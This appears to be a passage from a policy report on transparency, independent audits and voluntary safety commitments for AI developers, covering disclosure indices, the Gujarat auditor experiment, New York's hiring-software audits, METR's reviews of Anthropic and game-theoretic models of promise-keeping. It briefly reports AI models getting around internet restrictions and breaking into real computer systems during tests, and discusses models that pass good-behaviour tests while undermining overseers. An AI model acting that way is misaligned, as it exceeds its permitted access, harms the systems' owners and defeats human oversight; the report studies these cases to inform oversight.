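The rise in 2024 had much to do with a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. The next year they asked developers to submit reports, and the developers disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. This is some evidence that public scoring also disciplines companies, since it led them to release information they had kept private.

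Scores then fell overall. Meta dropped from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. Part of the overall fall is artificial, because the researchers introduced harder indicators and added companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek, that had not taken part before. But they also found that developers were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Someone claiming harm would most need the information on effects after release. The large American developers scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little to gain from a high one.

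A high score on the index shows that a company discloses a lot, not that its models are safe or its disclosures accurate. The index does not measure timing, so a company can get the same point whether it publishes a document before or after release.

The AI Agent Index examines agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing, buying or writing code with limited supervision. For the 2025 edition, published in February 2026, a team led by Leon Staufer at the University of Cambridge chose 30 prominent agents and looked for public information on each under 45 headings. The team gave developers a chance to correct the results. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety document about the agent itself: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The team found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and none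 from outside testers for 23.

Companies that build agents on someone else's model can cite the developer's published system card, but it covers only part of the risk. An agent that can send email or spend money can do damage that a chatbot cannot, and the card may not cover the permissions another company has given the agent.

The figures from the two editions do not show whether disclosure is getting better or worse. The previous edition covered 67 agents and found that about a fifth had a published safety policy and fewer than a tenth reported an outside safety evaluation. It included many small and academic projects, and a general safety policy is easier to publish than test results for a particular agent.

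### Reasons for withholding, and partial remedies

Organisations give three main reasons for not publishing more. The first is security. When CTV News asked about software to detect guns in postal X-rays, the Canadian border agency declined to discuss details of its targeting because disclosure "may render them ineffective". Security is a good reason to withhold what the software fails to recognise, but a weaker reason to withhold whether the agency has assessed the software or how many innocent parcels the agency opens.

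Companies usually withhold information to protect trade secrets, which can leave even their customers uninformed. In 2020 England's Court of Appeal heard a challenge by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The police could not establish whether the software was biased by sex or race, partly because its manufacturer would not reveal details of the training data. The judges found the company's position understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police from their legal duty to investigate. A public body can avoid this problem by insisting on access before it buys. Competitors can also learn much less from test results than from code or training data, which is why Reisman and colleagues wanted suppliers to waive secrecy for test results.

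The third reason is privacy, because an assessment of a welfare tool may draw on case files that nobody should publish. Totals and error rates rarely identify anyone, although they can when a group is very small. De Troya and colleagues also cite the cost of preparing documents for publication, which burdens small public bodies most. They note that readers can learn little about a decision from source code without the data behind it.

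None of these reasons explains the most important gap in the Dutch case, because the city had no error rate to withhold. When the information does exist, an organisation can publish a redacted version. Redaction works best if the organisation marks and explains each deletion, because readers can then see what kind of evidence is missing and argue about whether the reason applies.

Another option is to give fuller information to intermediaries who can understand and act on it. Rotterdam's auditors and Nieuwenhuizen both favour this over trying to inform every citizen. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that a Canadian immigration lawyer already uses the published assessments to understand systems that affect clients. That lawyer could do more with the unpublished bias tests. Municipal ombudsmen in the Netherlands have more power because the city must cooperate with their investigations.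 Civil society organisations lack that power, and participants in the Dutch study expected freedom-of-information requests to be too difficult for most citizens.

An intermediary who may not repeat what confidential documents contain can reassure or warn the public, but cannot give anyone else the grounds for an objection. Private developers also have no equivalent of the municipal ombudsman, so they usually choose who sees their confidential material.

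### Whether publication has changed a system

There appears to be no well-documented case of outsiders using a published AI impact assessment alone to get a system changed or dropped. The studies of Canada and the Netherlands report none. Such cases could go unrecorded, since a department that improves a system after a complaint has little reason to publicize it. Assessments may also stop some bad projects before outsiders hear of them.

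Bridges won the appeal against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition, partly because the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient. The force had wrongly assumed in the assessment that its use of the technology did not infringe people's right to privacy, which gave Bridges a specific error to challenge. But the law required this assessment, and the court would have had nothing to enforce if a voluntary one had contained the same flaw. The force later resumed its use of facial recognition under revised policies.

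In the other case, Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. *MIT Technology Review* described in 2025 how the city consulted experts, tested the model for bias and corrected it when it wrongly flagged too many people with a migrant background. A council representing welfare recipients still objected to the project. The city tried the model on real applications in 2023, found that it was now biased against other groups, including women, and dropped it. The city made that decision based on its own measurements, rather than on anything an outsider had found by reading a published assessment.

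## Audits, auditors and whether findings are acted on

Readers of a published assessment can rarely tell whether it is accurate. An audit can test the assessment's claims, but the value of the audit depends on who carries it out, what the auditors are allowed to see and publish, and whether anyone has to act on the findings.

### Types of audit

An organisation's own staff carry out internal audits, ideally in a team that does not report to the people who built the system. They can see almost everything and know where to look, but their employer decides what to do with the findings. An outside firm hired by the organisation has a professional reputation to protect, but it also wants to be hired again. Independent investigators, such as academics, journalists and some non-profits, choose their own questions and have no client to please, but they often have only the access an ordinary customer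 gets.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls these first-party, second-party and third-party evaluation and places them on a spectrum of independence. It argues that policymakers pay too much attention to in-house and contracted testing before release. Independent researchers are far more numerous, cover subjects that a company's staff may not think of, and can respond quickly to new problems. Many people use "third-party" more loosely, to include outside testers under contract to the company.

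Audits also differ in what they examine. An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 checks its procedures, while a team that tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon tests a model. Each can miss what the other would find. In the invented kidney example, testers with access to the finished model might discover that it recommends dangerous doses, but they would not learn that the developer had cancelled a planned trial. An auditor of the company's procedures could find the cancellation in meeting minutes without knowing whether the doses were wrong.

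Until recently, outside evaluators of the most capable models mostly ran tests, and did so remotely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that they usually accessed a model through an external interface before release, which reveals little about how a developer uses AI internally. In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Testing the version intended for customers might not have revealed the faulty restrictions.

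The paper recommends embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, carried out the first in March 2026 and later investigated the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

### What makes an audit informative

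An auditor first needs criteria. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accounting rules, but nobody has agreed on equivalent rules for the risk that an AI system escapes human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is therefore premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised claims about this risk for an auditor to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine its overseers. A model that does well on a test of good behaviour may have just learned to pass that test. An auditor's private verdict would do little to help develop standards, so Cotra concludes that the evidence itself should be public, allowing people to argue about it and gradually develop them.

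An auditor's access to evidence determines which criteria it can apply. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers hold most of the evidence, so they largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays for it and what the public learns. Even if a company never interferes with a result, it can steer evaluators towards subjects where it expects to do well.

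Publication terms also vary. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that some evaluators could publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, while in other cases the company published its own summary of the main findings. When the company writes the summary, the evaluator may have no way to correct it if it is too flattering.

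Readers can judge an audit only if the evaluator discloses how it was done. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for evaluation reports that covers who the auditors are, what they examined, what methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. A completed checklist would show, for example, whether auditors who found no problem had spent three months with the internal logs or a week with the public chatbot.

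After an informative audit, someone also needs to check whether the organisation fixed the problems the auditors found. Without this follow-up, an organisation can commission excellent audits every year and ignore their findings.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. From 1996, the state required its more polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm and send the report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee.

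*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Soon after the auditors' visits, engineers from local colleges repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept the old system.

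Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particles in chimney smoke. Independent measurements put the share at 59 percent. The auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit, which suggests that many of them invented readings that would pass.

The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully when the plant was not choosing and paying them, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

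Pollution fell as well. Plants under the new rules ended up 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others on an index of several pollutants. The average change was modest, and most of it came from plants with very high emissions. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator could order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off.

### What carries over to AI

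The problem in Gujarat that most clearly applies to AI is the conflict of interest. An AI developer that selects its own evaluator can choose one it expects to be lenient, and the evaluator knows the developer may not hire it again after a harsh report. The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in 2026 includes a promise to hire external auditors, and the Gujarat results are a reason to ask who will choose them. Developers could pay into a common fund and let another body appoint the auditors. Neither step requires agreement on how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system.

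The experiment does not show that this would be enough, because Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once and could not say how much each change contributed. Repeat measurements may have been essential, and they are hard to copy in AI. In Gujarat, a second team could remeasure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second team of AI evaluators would need its own access to confidential systems, and two competent teams could disagree about whether a model was hiding its intentions.

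Assigning auditors at random also works best with hundreds of plants and a large pool of auditors, but only a handful of developers build the most capable models, and few organisations have the staff to examine them. The factories cut their emissions because a regulator would read the reports and could punish them. An AI company whose voluntary audit turned out badly might face only embarrassment, so more truthful audits would not necessarily lead to safer models. Dishonesty was the Indian auditors' main failing, but even an honest AI auditor may be unable to tell whether a system is safe.

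### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires bias audits of software that employers use to score or rank candidates for a job or promotion in the city. Before using such a tool, an employer must have had an independent auditor examine it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

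The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them. If the software selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but New York City's Local Law 144 does not set a minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4, keep using the software and still comply with the city's law, although it might be sued under other laws.

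The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the software company. But the employer or the software company normally chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as the factories did in Gujarat.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13.

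Those figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, a term the city's rules define narrowly. An employer that lets a recruiter consider other factors freely may decide that its software falls outside the law, and it does not have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for the result. When an investigator finds no audit, the employer may be breaking the law, may have concluded that the law does not apply, or may not use such software at all. An employer with an unfavourable audit also has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply, because publishing the audit, as the law requires, could help a rejected candidate to sue.

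The Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring software between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about such software to the city's helpline, and operators misdirected 75 percent of them. When the department checked 32 companies itself, it found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

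The small number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because candidates can complain about a missing audit only if they know that software assessed them. They would normally learn this from a notice, which the employer has also failed to provide. Even candidates who knew had trouble reaching the right office.

Local Law 144 has several features that voluntary schemes lack, including a duty to publish and a financial penalty. It still produced few published audits, because employers could decide for themselves whether it applied to them and the city seldom checked. A legislature that wanted to avoid this could require every large employer to declare whether it uses such software and, if it considers itself exempt, why, so that inspectors could check those claims.

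### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers' arrangements with METR are voluntary, but some go much deeper than a New York bias audit. According to its page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to models. The page lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR therefore doesn't depend on fees, but it still needs companies to give it access to models that are not freely available.

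In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. METR responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which the reviewers describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and did not have the wider access that the company later offered. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. After receiving Anthropic's comments, the reviewers changed some wording and clarified some points but did not change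 their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic had correctly rated the risk as low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement with the rating is therefore a much weaker endorsement than it appears. If a model is considered safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that reason will weaken as models improve.

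Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public knows about the discrepancy because Anthropic let outsiders who had read the full text mention it. But readers cannot see the examples, so they cannot judge how serious the weakness is.

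Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to better terms. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, an article for a Japanese news site, that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis under these terms.

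Greater access did not lead to fuller publication. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

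The reason Anthropic gave is serious, because details of how a company speeds up AI research could help any competitor. But the same problem will recur whenever an auditor examines a developer's most valuable work. The more access an auditor has, the more evidence it finds that the company has good reason to keep secret. The public then has to rely on the auditor's judgement, which Cotra hoped to avoid.

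METR's judgement has sometimes differed from Anthropic's. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can raise such disagreements with Anthropic even without seeing all the evidence.

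The table compares four of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Criteria | Access | Choice and payment of auditor | Who sees the findings | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Legal pollution limits | Plant visits | Plant chooses and pays | Regulator | Possible closure, but few honest reports |
| Gujarat, new system | Legal pollution limits | Plant visits, with repeat measurements | Random choice, central fund | Regulator | Possible closure |
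| New York bias audit | Impact ratios, no minimum | Data on candidates' results | Employer or software company usually chooses and pays | Public gets a summary | None under this law |
| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic's own claim about risk | Internal risk report only | Anthropic engaged METR, which takes no payment for evaluations | Public, subject to a veto that Anthropic did not use | None that METR can impose |

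Some critics doubt that METR is independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The article also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

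The comparison with bank supervisors does make the voluntary arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. The argument about social ties is harder to assess. Such ties could make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass friends, but METR's published criticism of Anthropic's reports suggests that it is willing to criticize them at least some of the time. Much of the expertise needed to evaluate frontier models also belongs to a small professional community, so a rule as strict as the accountants' might exclude many of the people able to do the work.

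Outside scrutiny can also improve a company's own checks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were meant to be simulated. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization, staff discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

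### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave conflicting accounts of why the company had fired them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October and linked them to an allegation that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI responded the next day.

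OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not specify what the researchers had shared or which policies they had violated.

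The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The letter also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

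The public evidence does not show who is right. A company may legitimately dismiss people who leak trade secrets, even to a safety organisation, and OpenAI may have details it cannot publish without harming the researchers or itself. A company could also apply a confidentiality rule more strictly to employees whose disclosures embarrass it. Whatever happened, METR still published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August.

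The dispute could affect later audits even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator has a strong reason to say less, and the evaluator may then miss a problem without knowing that information was withheld. A developer could reduce this risk by agreeing written rules with the evaluator in advance on what staff may disclose, and by letting someone other than the employee's managers decide whether the employee broke those rules.

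### Whether developers act on findings

An audit can have clear criteria, good access and an independent author and still change nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on this. It covers 449 evaluation reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026. It identifies 1,120 distinct findings in these reports and examines whether there is public evidence that companies or policymakers responded to them.

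Many of the findings did not call for a response, so the researchers narrowed them to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, as defined by the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

They found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 of the 179 findings (86 percent). To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding.

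The researchers documented that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 percent figure can include dangers that companies addressed, so it is not the share they ignored. Suppose an outside team shows that people can get a model to help with a cyberattack by splitting the request into harmless-looking parts. The developer trains a new filter within a week and mentions "improved safeguards" in its release notes. Even if the filter solves the problem, the study would record no adequate response, because the company did not describe the fix or connect it to the team's work.

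A developer may have reasons to keep a fix quiet. A detailed description could help attackers get around it, and a company being sued might not want to admit that an earlier model was unsafe. A developer that had already found the flaw itself may also see no reason to credit the outside team. For findings published in the summer of 2026, the company may still have been working on a fix when the researchers finished. The true share of findings that led to some change is therefore probably higher than 14 percent, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

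A company that has fixed a publicly known fault usually benefits from announcing it, so silence makes it somewhat more likely that there was no fix. Public records can also overstate how well companies respond, because a company that publishes a specific mitigation and credits the evaluators could count as having responded even if the mitigation did not work. Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently in a way that others can attribute and verify.

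When a developer acts on a finding but doesn't document it, anyone trying to challenge the developer is in much the same position as if it had done nothing. A team that reports a flaw and hears nothing does not know whether to test again, warn the public or move on. It could repeat the original test on the current model, but many tests require special access, which the developer would have to grant again.

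Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Some of these procedures don't require the power to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But when it addresses one to the Department of Transportation, the Secretary must by law reply within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it and giving reasons for any refusal. The Board keeps a public record of each recommendation and of whether it considers the response acceptable. Even without a law, AI developers could promise to answer significant findings on similar terms, and their answers need not reveal the technical details of a fix.

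## Why a developer would keep a commitment that does not bind it

A developer that promised to answer every significant audit finding could later go back on its word without breaking any law. It might still keep the promise, either because its managers believe in it or because breaking it would hurt the company in ways that don't depend on a court or regulator.

### Pressures that can replace legal penalties

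A developer may keep a voluntary commitment because its customers could otherwise buy from someone else. In the invented kidney example, the developer had a reason to keep its certificate because hospitals looked for one before buying software. But customers reward only what they care about and can check, and they may care little about a risk that falls on other people. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties the firms expected from them, so a certificate alone was a poor guide to a firm's conduct.

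Investors may withhold money if they expect a broken commitment to end in a lawsuit or a scandal, though they may also press the developer to release earlier. Insurers can make cover conditional on following a standard, and Gutierrez and colleagues cite nanotechnology as a precedent. This condition influences a developer only if it wants insurance, and no insurer could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

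Employees can object, resign or talk to the press, and AI companies find skilled researchers hard to replace. However, staff do not always push for caution. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within days.

Journalists and campaigners can damage a company's reputation, which matters to all these groups, and governments can threaten to regulate. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, management scholar Andrew King argues that effective industry programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation. He says they also need clear and impartial checks on compliance.

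### The compliance calculation

A developer that cares only about its own interests will keep a commitment when

cost of complying < chance of detection × loss if detected.

Suppose a developer has promised to run a safety test that would delay a release and cost it $10 million. If outsiders discovered that it had skipped the test, lost sales and other damage would cost it $30 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss from skipping the test is 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million, which is less than the $10 million cost of running it, so the developer skips it.

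Now suppose the developer has to publish its test records, which raises the chance of detection to 0.5. The expected loss from skipping the test becomes 15, so running the test is cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance of detection is one in three.

Then a rival releases a similar model early. Every week of delay now loses customers, which raises the cost of complying to 20. The expected loss from skipping the test is still 15, so the developer skips it again. Outsiders would have to raise the chance of detection above two-thirds, or the loss from being caught above 40, to change its decision.

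Records, publication and independent checks make a broken commitment more likely to be detected, but they achieve little if nobody reacts to what they reveal. A developer that would lose only 8 from being caught would skip a test that cost 10, even if it was certain to be caught.

A developer that wrote its own commitment can also withdraw it openly. Suppose the resulting criticism would cost it 12, while secretly skipping a test has an expected cost of 15. The developer will run a test that costs 10, but if the test costs 20, withdrawing the commitment is the cheapest option. Better detection raises the expected cost of skipping tests secretly, so it can lead developers to weaken their promises instead of keeping them.

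A developer may also decide that the commitment does not apply. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required extra safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities. According to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it, the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But when a company measures its own models against its own thresholds, a generous reading of the results can let it avoid the required safeguards entirely, and outsiders will find that harder to detect than a skipped test.

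Managers can only guess at the chance of detection and the resulting loss. The calculation also leaves out that some safety tests pay for themselves by catching faults that would have annoyed customers, and that some people keep promises at a loss because they think they should. The rule is most useful for predicting the direction of change, such as what a developer will be tempted to do when a competitor gets ahead.

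### A game between two developers

What a developer loses by keeping a commitment and the penalty it faces for breaking one can each depend on what a rival does. Suppose two developers have each promised not to release a powerful model until they have finished testing it. The table shows what each gains under three assumptions about reputation.

| Damage to reputation | Both keep | One breaks | Both break |
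|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 each | Breaker 4, keeper 1 | 2 each |
| Any breaker loses 1.5 | 3 each | Breaker 2.5, keeper 1 | 0.5 each |
| A breaker loses 1.5 only if the other keeps its word | 3 each | Breaker 2.5, keeper 1 | 2 each |

If breaking a promise does not damage a developer's reputation, the two developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does. If the rival keeps its promise, a developer gets 4 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it, and if the rival breaks its promise, the developer gets 2 by breaking its own and 1 by keeping it. Both therefore break their promises and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them.

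A penalty of 1.5 for breaking the promise reverses the result. A developer now does better by keeping its promise than by breaking it, whether the rival keeps its word (3 against 2.5) or not (1 against 0.5), so neither developer needs to trust the other.

However, reputation may not work so reliably. A company that breaks a promise its rival has kept looks bad by comparison. If both break their promises, each can say that this is how the industry works, and customers have no better-behaved company to turn to. If a developer's reputation suffers only when it alone breaks its promise, it gains more by keeping the promise when its rival keeps theirs (3 against 2.5) and by breaking it when its rival breaks theirs (2 against 1). "All keep" and "all break" are then both stable, because neither developer gains by changing course alone.

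The developers' expectations of each other determine which of the two outcomes occurs. With these figures, a developer should keep its promise only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Both could sincerely say they prefer mutual restraint and still break their promises because neither is confident enough that the other will keep its promise.

This helps explain why developers make safety pledges conditional on their competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A developer that promises unconditionally may be the only one to keep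 its word, and so receive a payoff of 1 instead of the 2 it would have received by breaking its promise too.

A conditional pledge can protect the company that makes it and also give rivals a reason to hold back. If a rival knows that the other developer will quickly match any breach, it has to choose between a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint and 2 for a race, because it can no longer get the 4 for breaching alone. This works only if the rival believes the other developer will hold back as long as it does, and if each can see what the other is doing. A developer that mistakes a rival's ordinary release for a breach could start the race it wanted to avoid. A pledge that depends on every competitor in the world joining may also never take effect, since a single company that refuses releases all the others.

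### Restraint without a penalty

Fear of a shared disaster can give a company reason to hold back even if nobody punishes it for going fast. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

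In the model, two firms continually choose how fast to improve their technology, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the game where reputation depends on the rival. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster or the firms put more weight on future profits. It is harder if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that breaks away can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal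 capabilities is important. System cards published on the day of release would come too late to alert a rival.

The two firms in the model know how risk grows as technology outpaces safety research. Real developers disagree about this, and one that wrongly believes the danger is small will race. The firms in the model also consider only their own lost profits. If they also considered the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain.

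Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race game in pairs. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

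Players' choices did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, although the researchers had expected more caution at the higher risk. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's behaviour, as players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

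The findings about rivals come from exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their main predictions failed, so other teams should test them again. The players were also individuals in a short game who each risked only a private setback, whereas a company's board has more time, more advice and more to lose. Still, the results give reason to doubt that larger penalties alone would make developers keep their promises during a close race.

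### Evidence from other industries

The chemical industry ran a voluntary programme without penalties for many years. Public opinion of American chemical companies fell sharply in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. In 1989 the industry's trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. It included more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed themselves each year, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

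King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They used a public register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those predicted from its size and type of production.

Firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they improved no faster afterwards. King and Lenox found signs of slower improvement among members in some statistical models, but the difference was not significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Its rate of improvement rose after the programme began, but almost all of that acceleration came from non-members. A trade association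 could have made Responsible Care look like a success by publishing only the overall fall in emissions.

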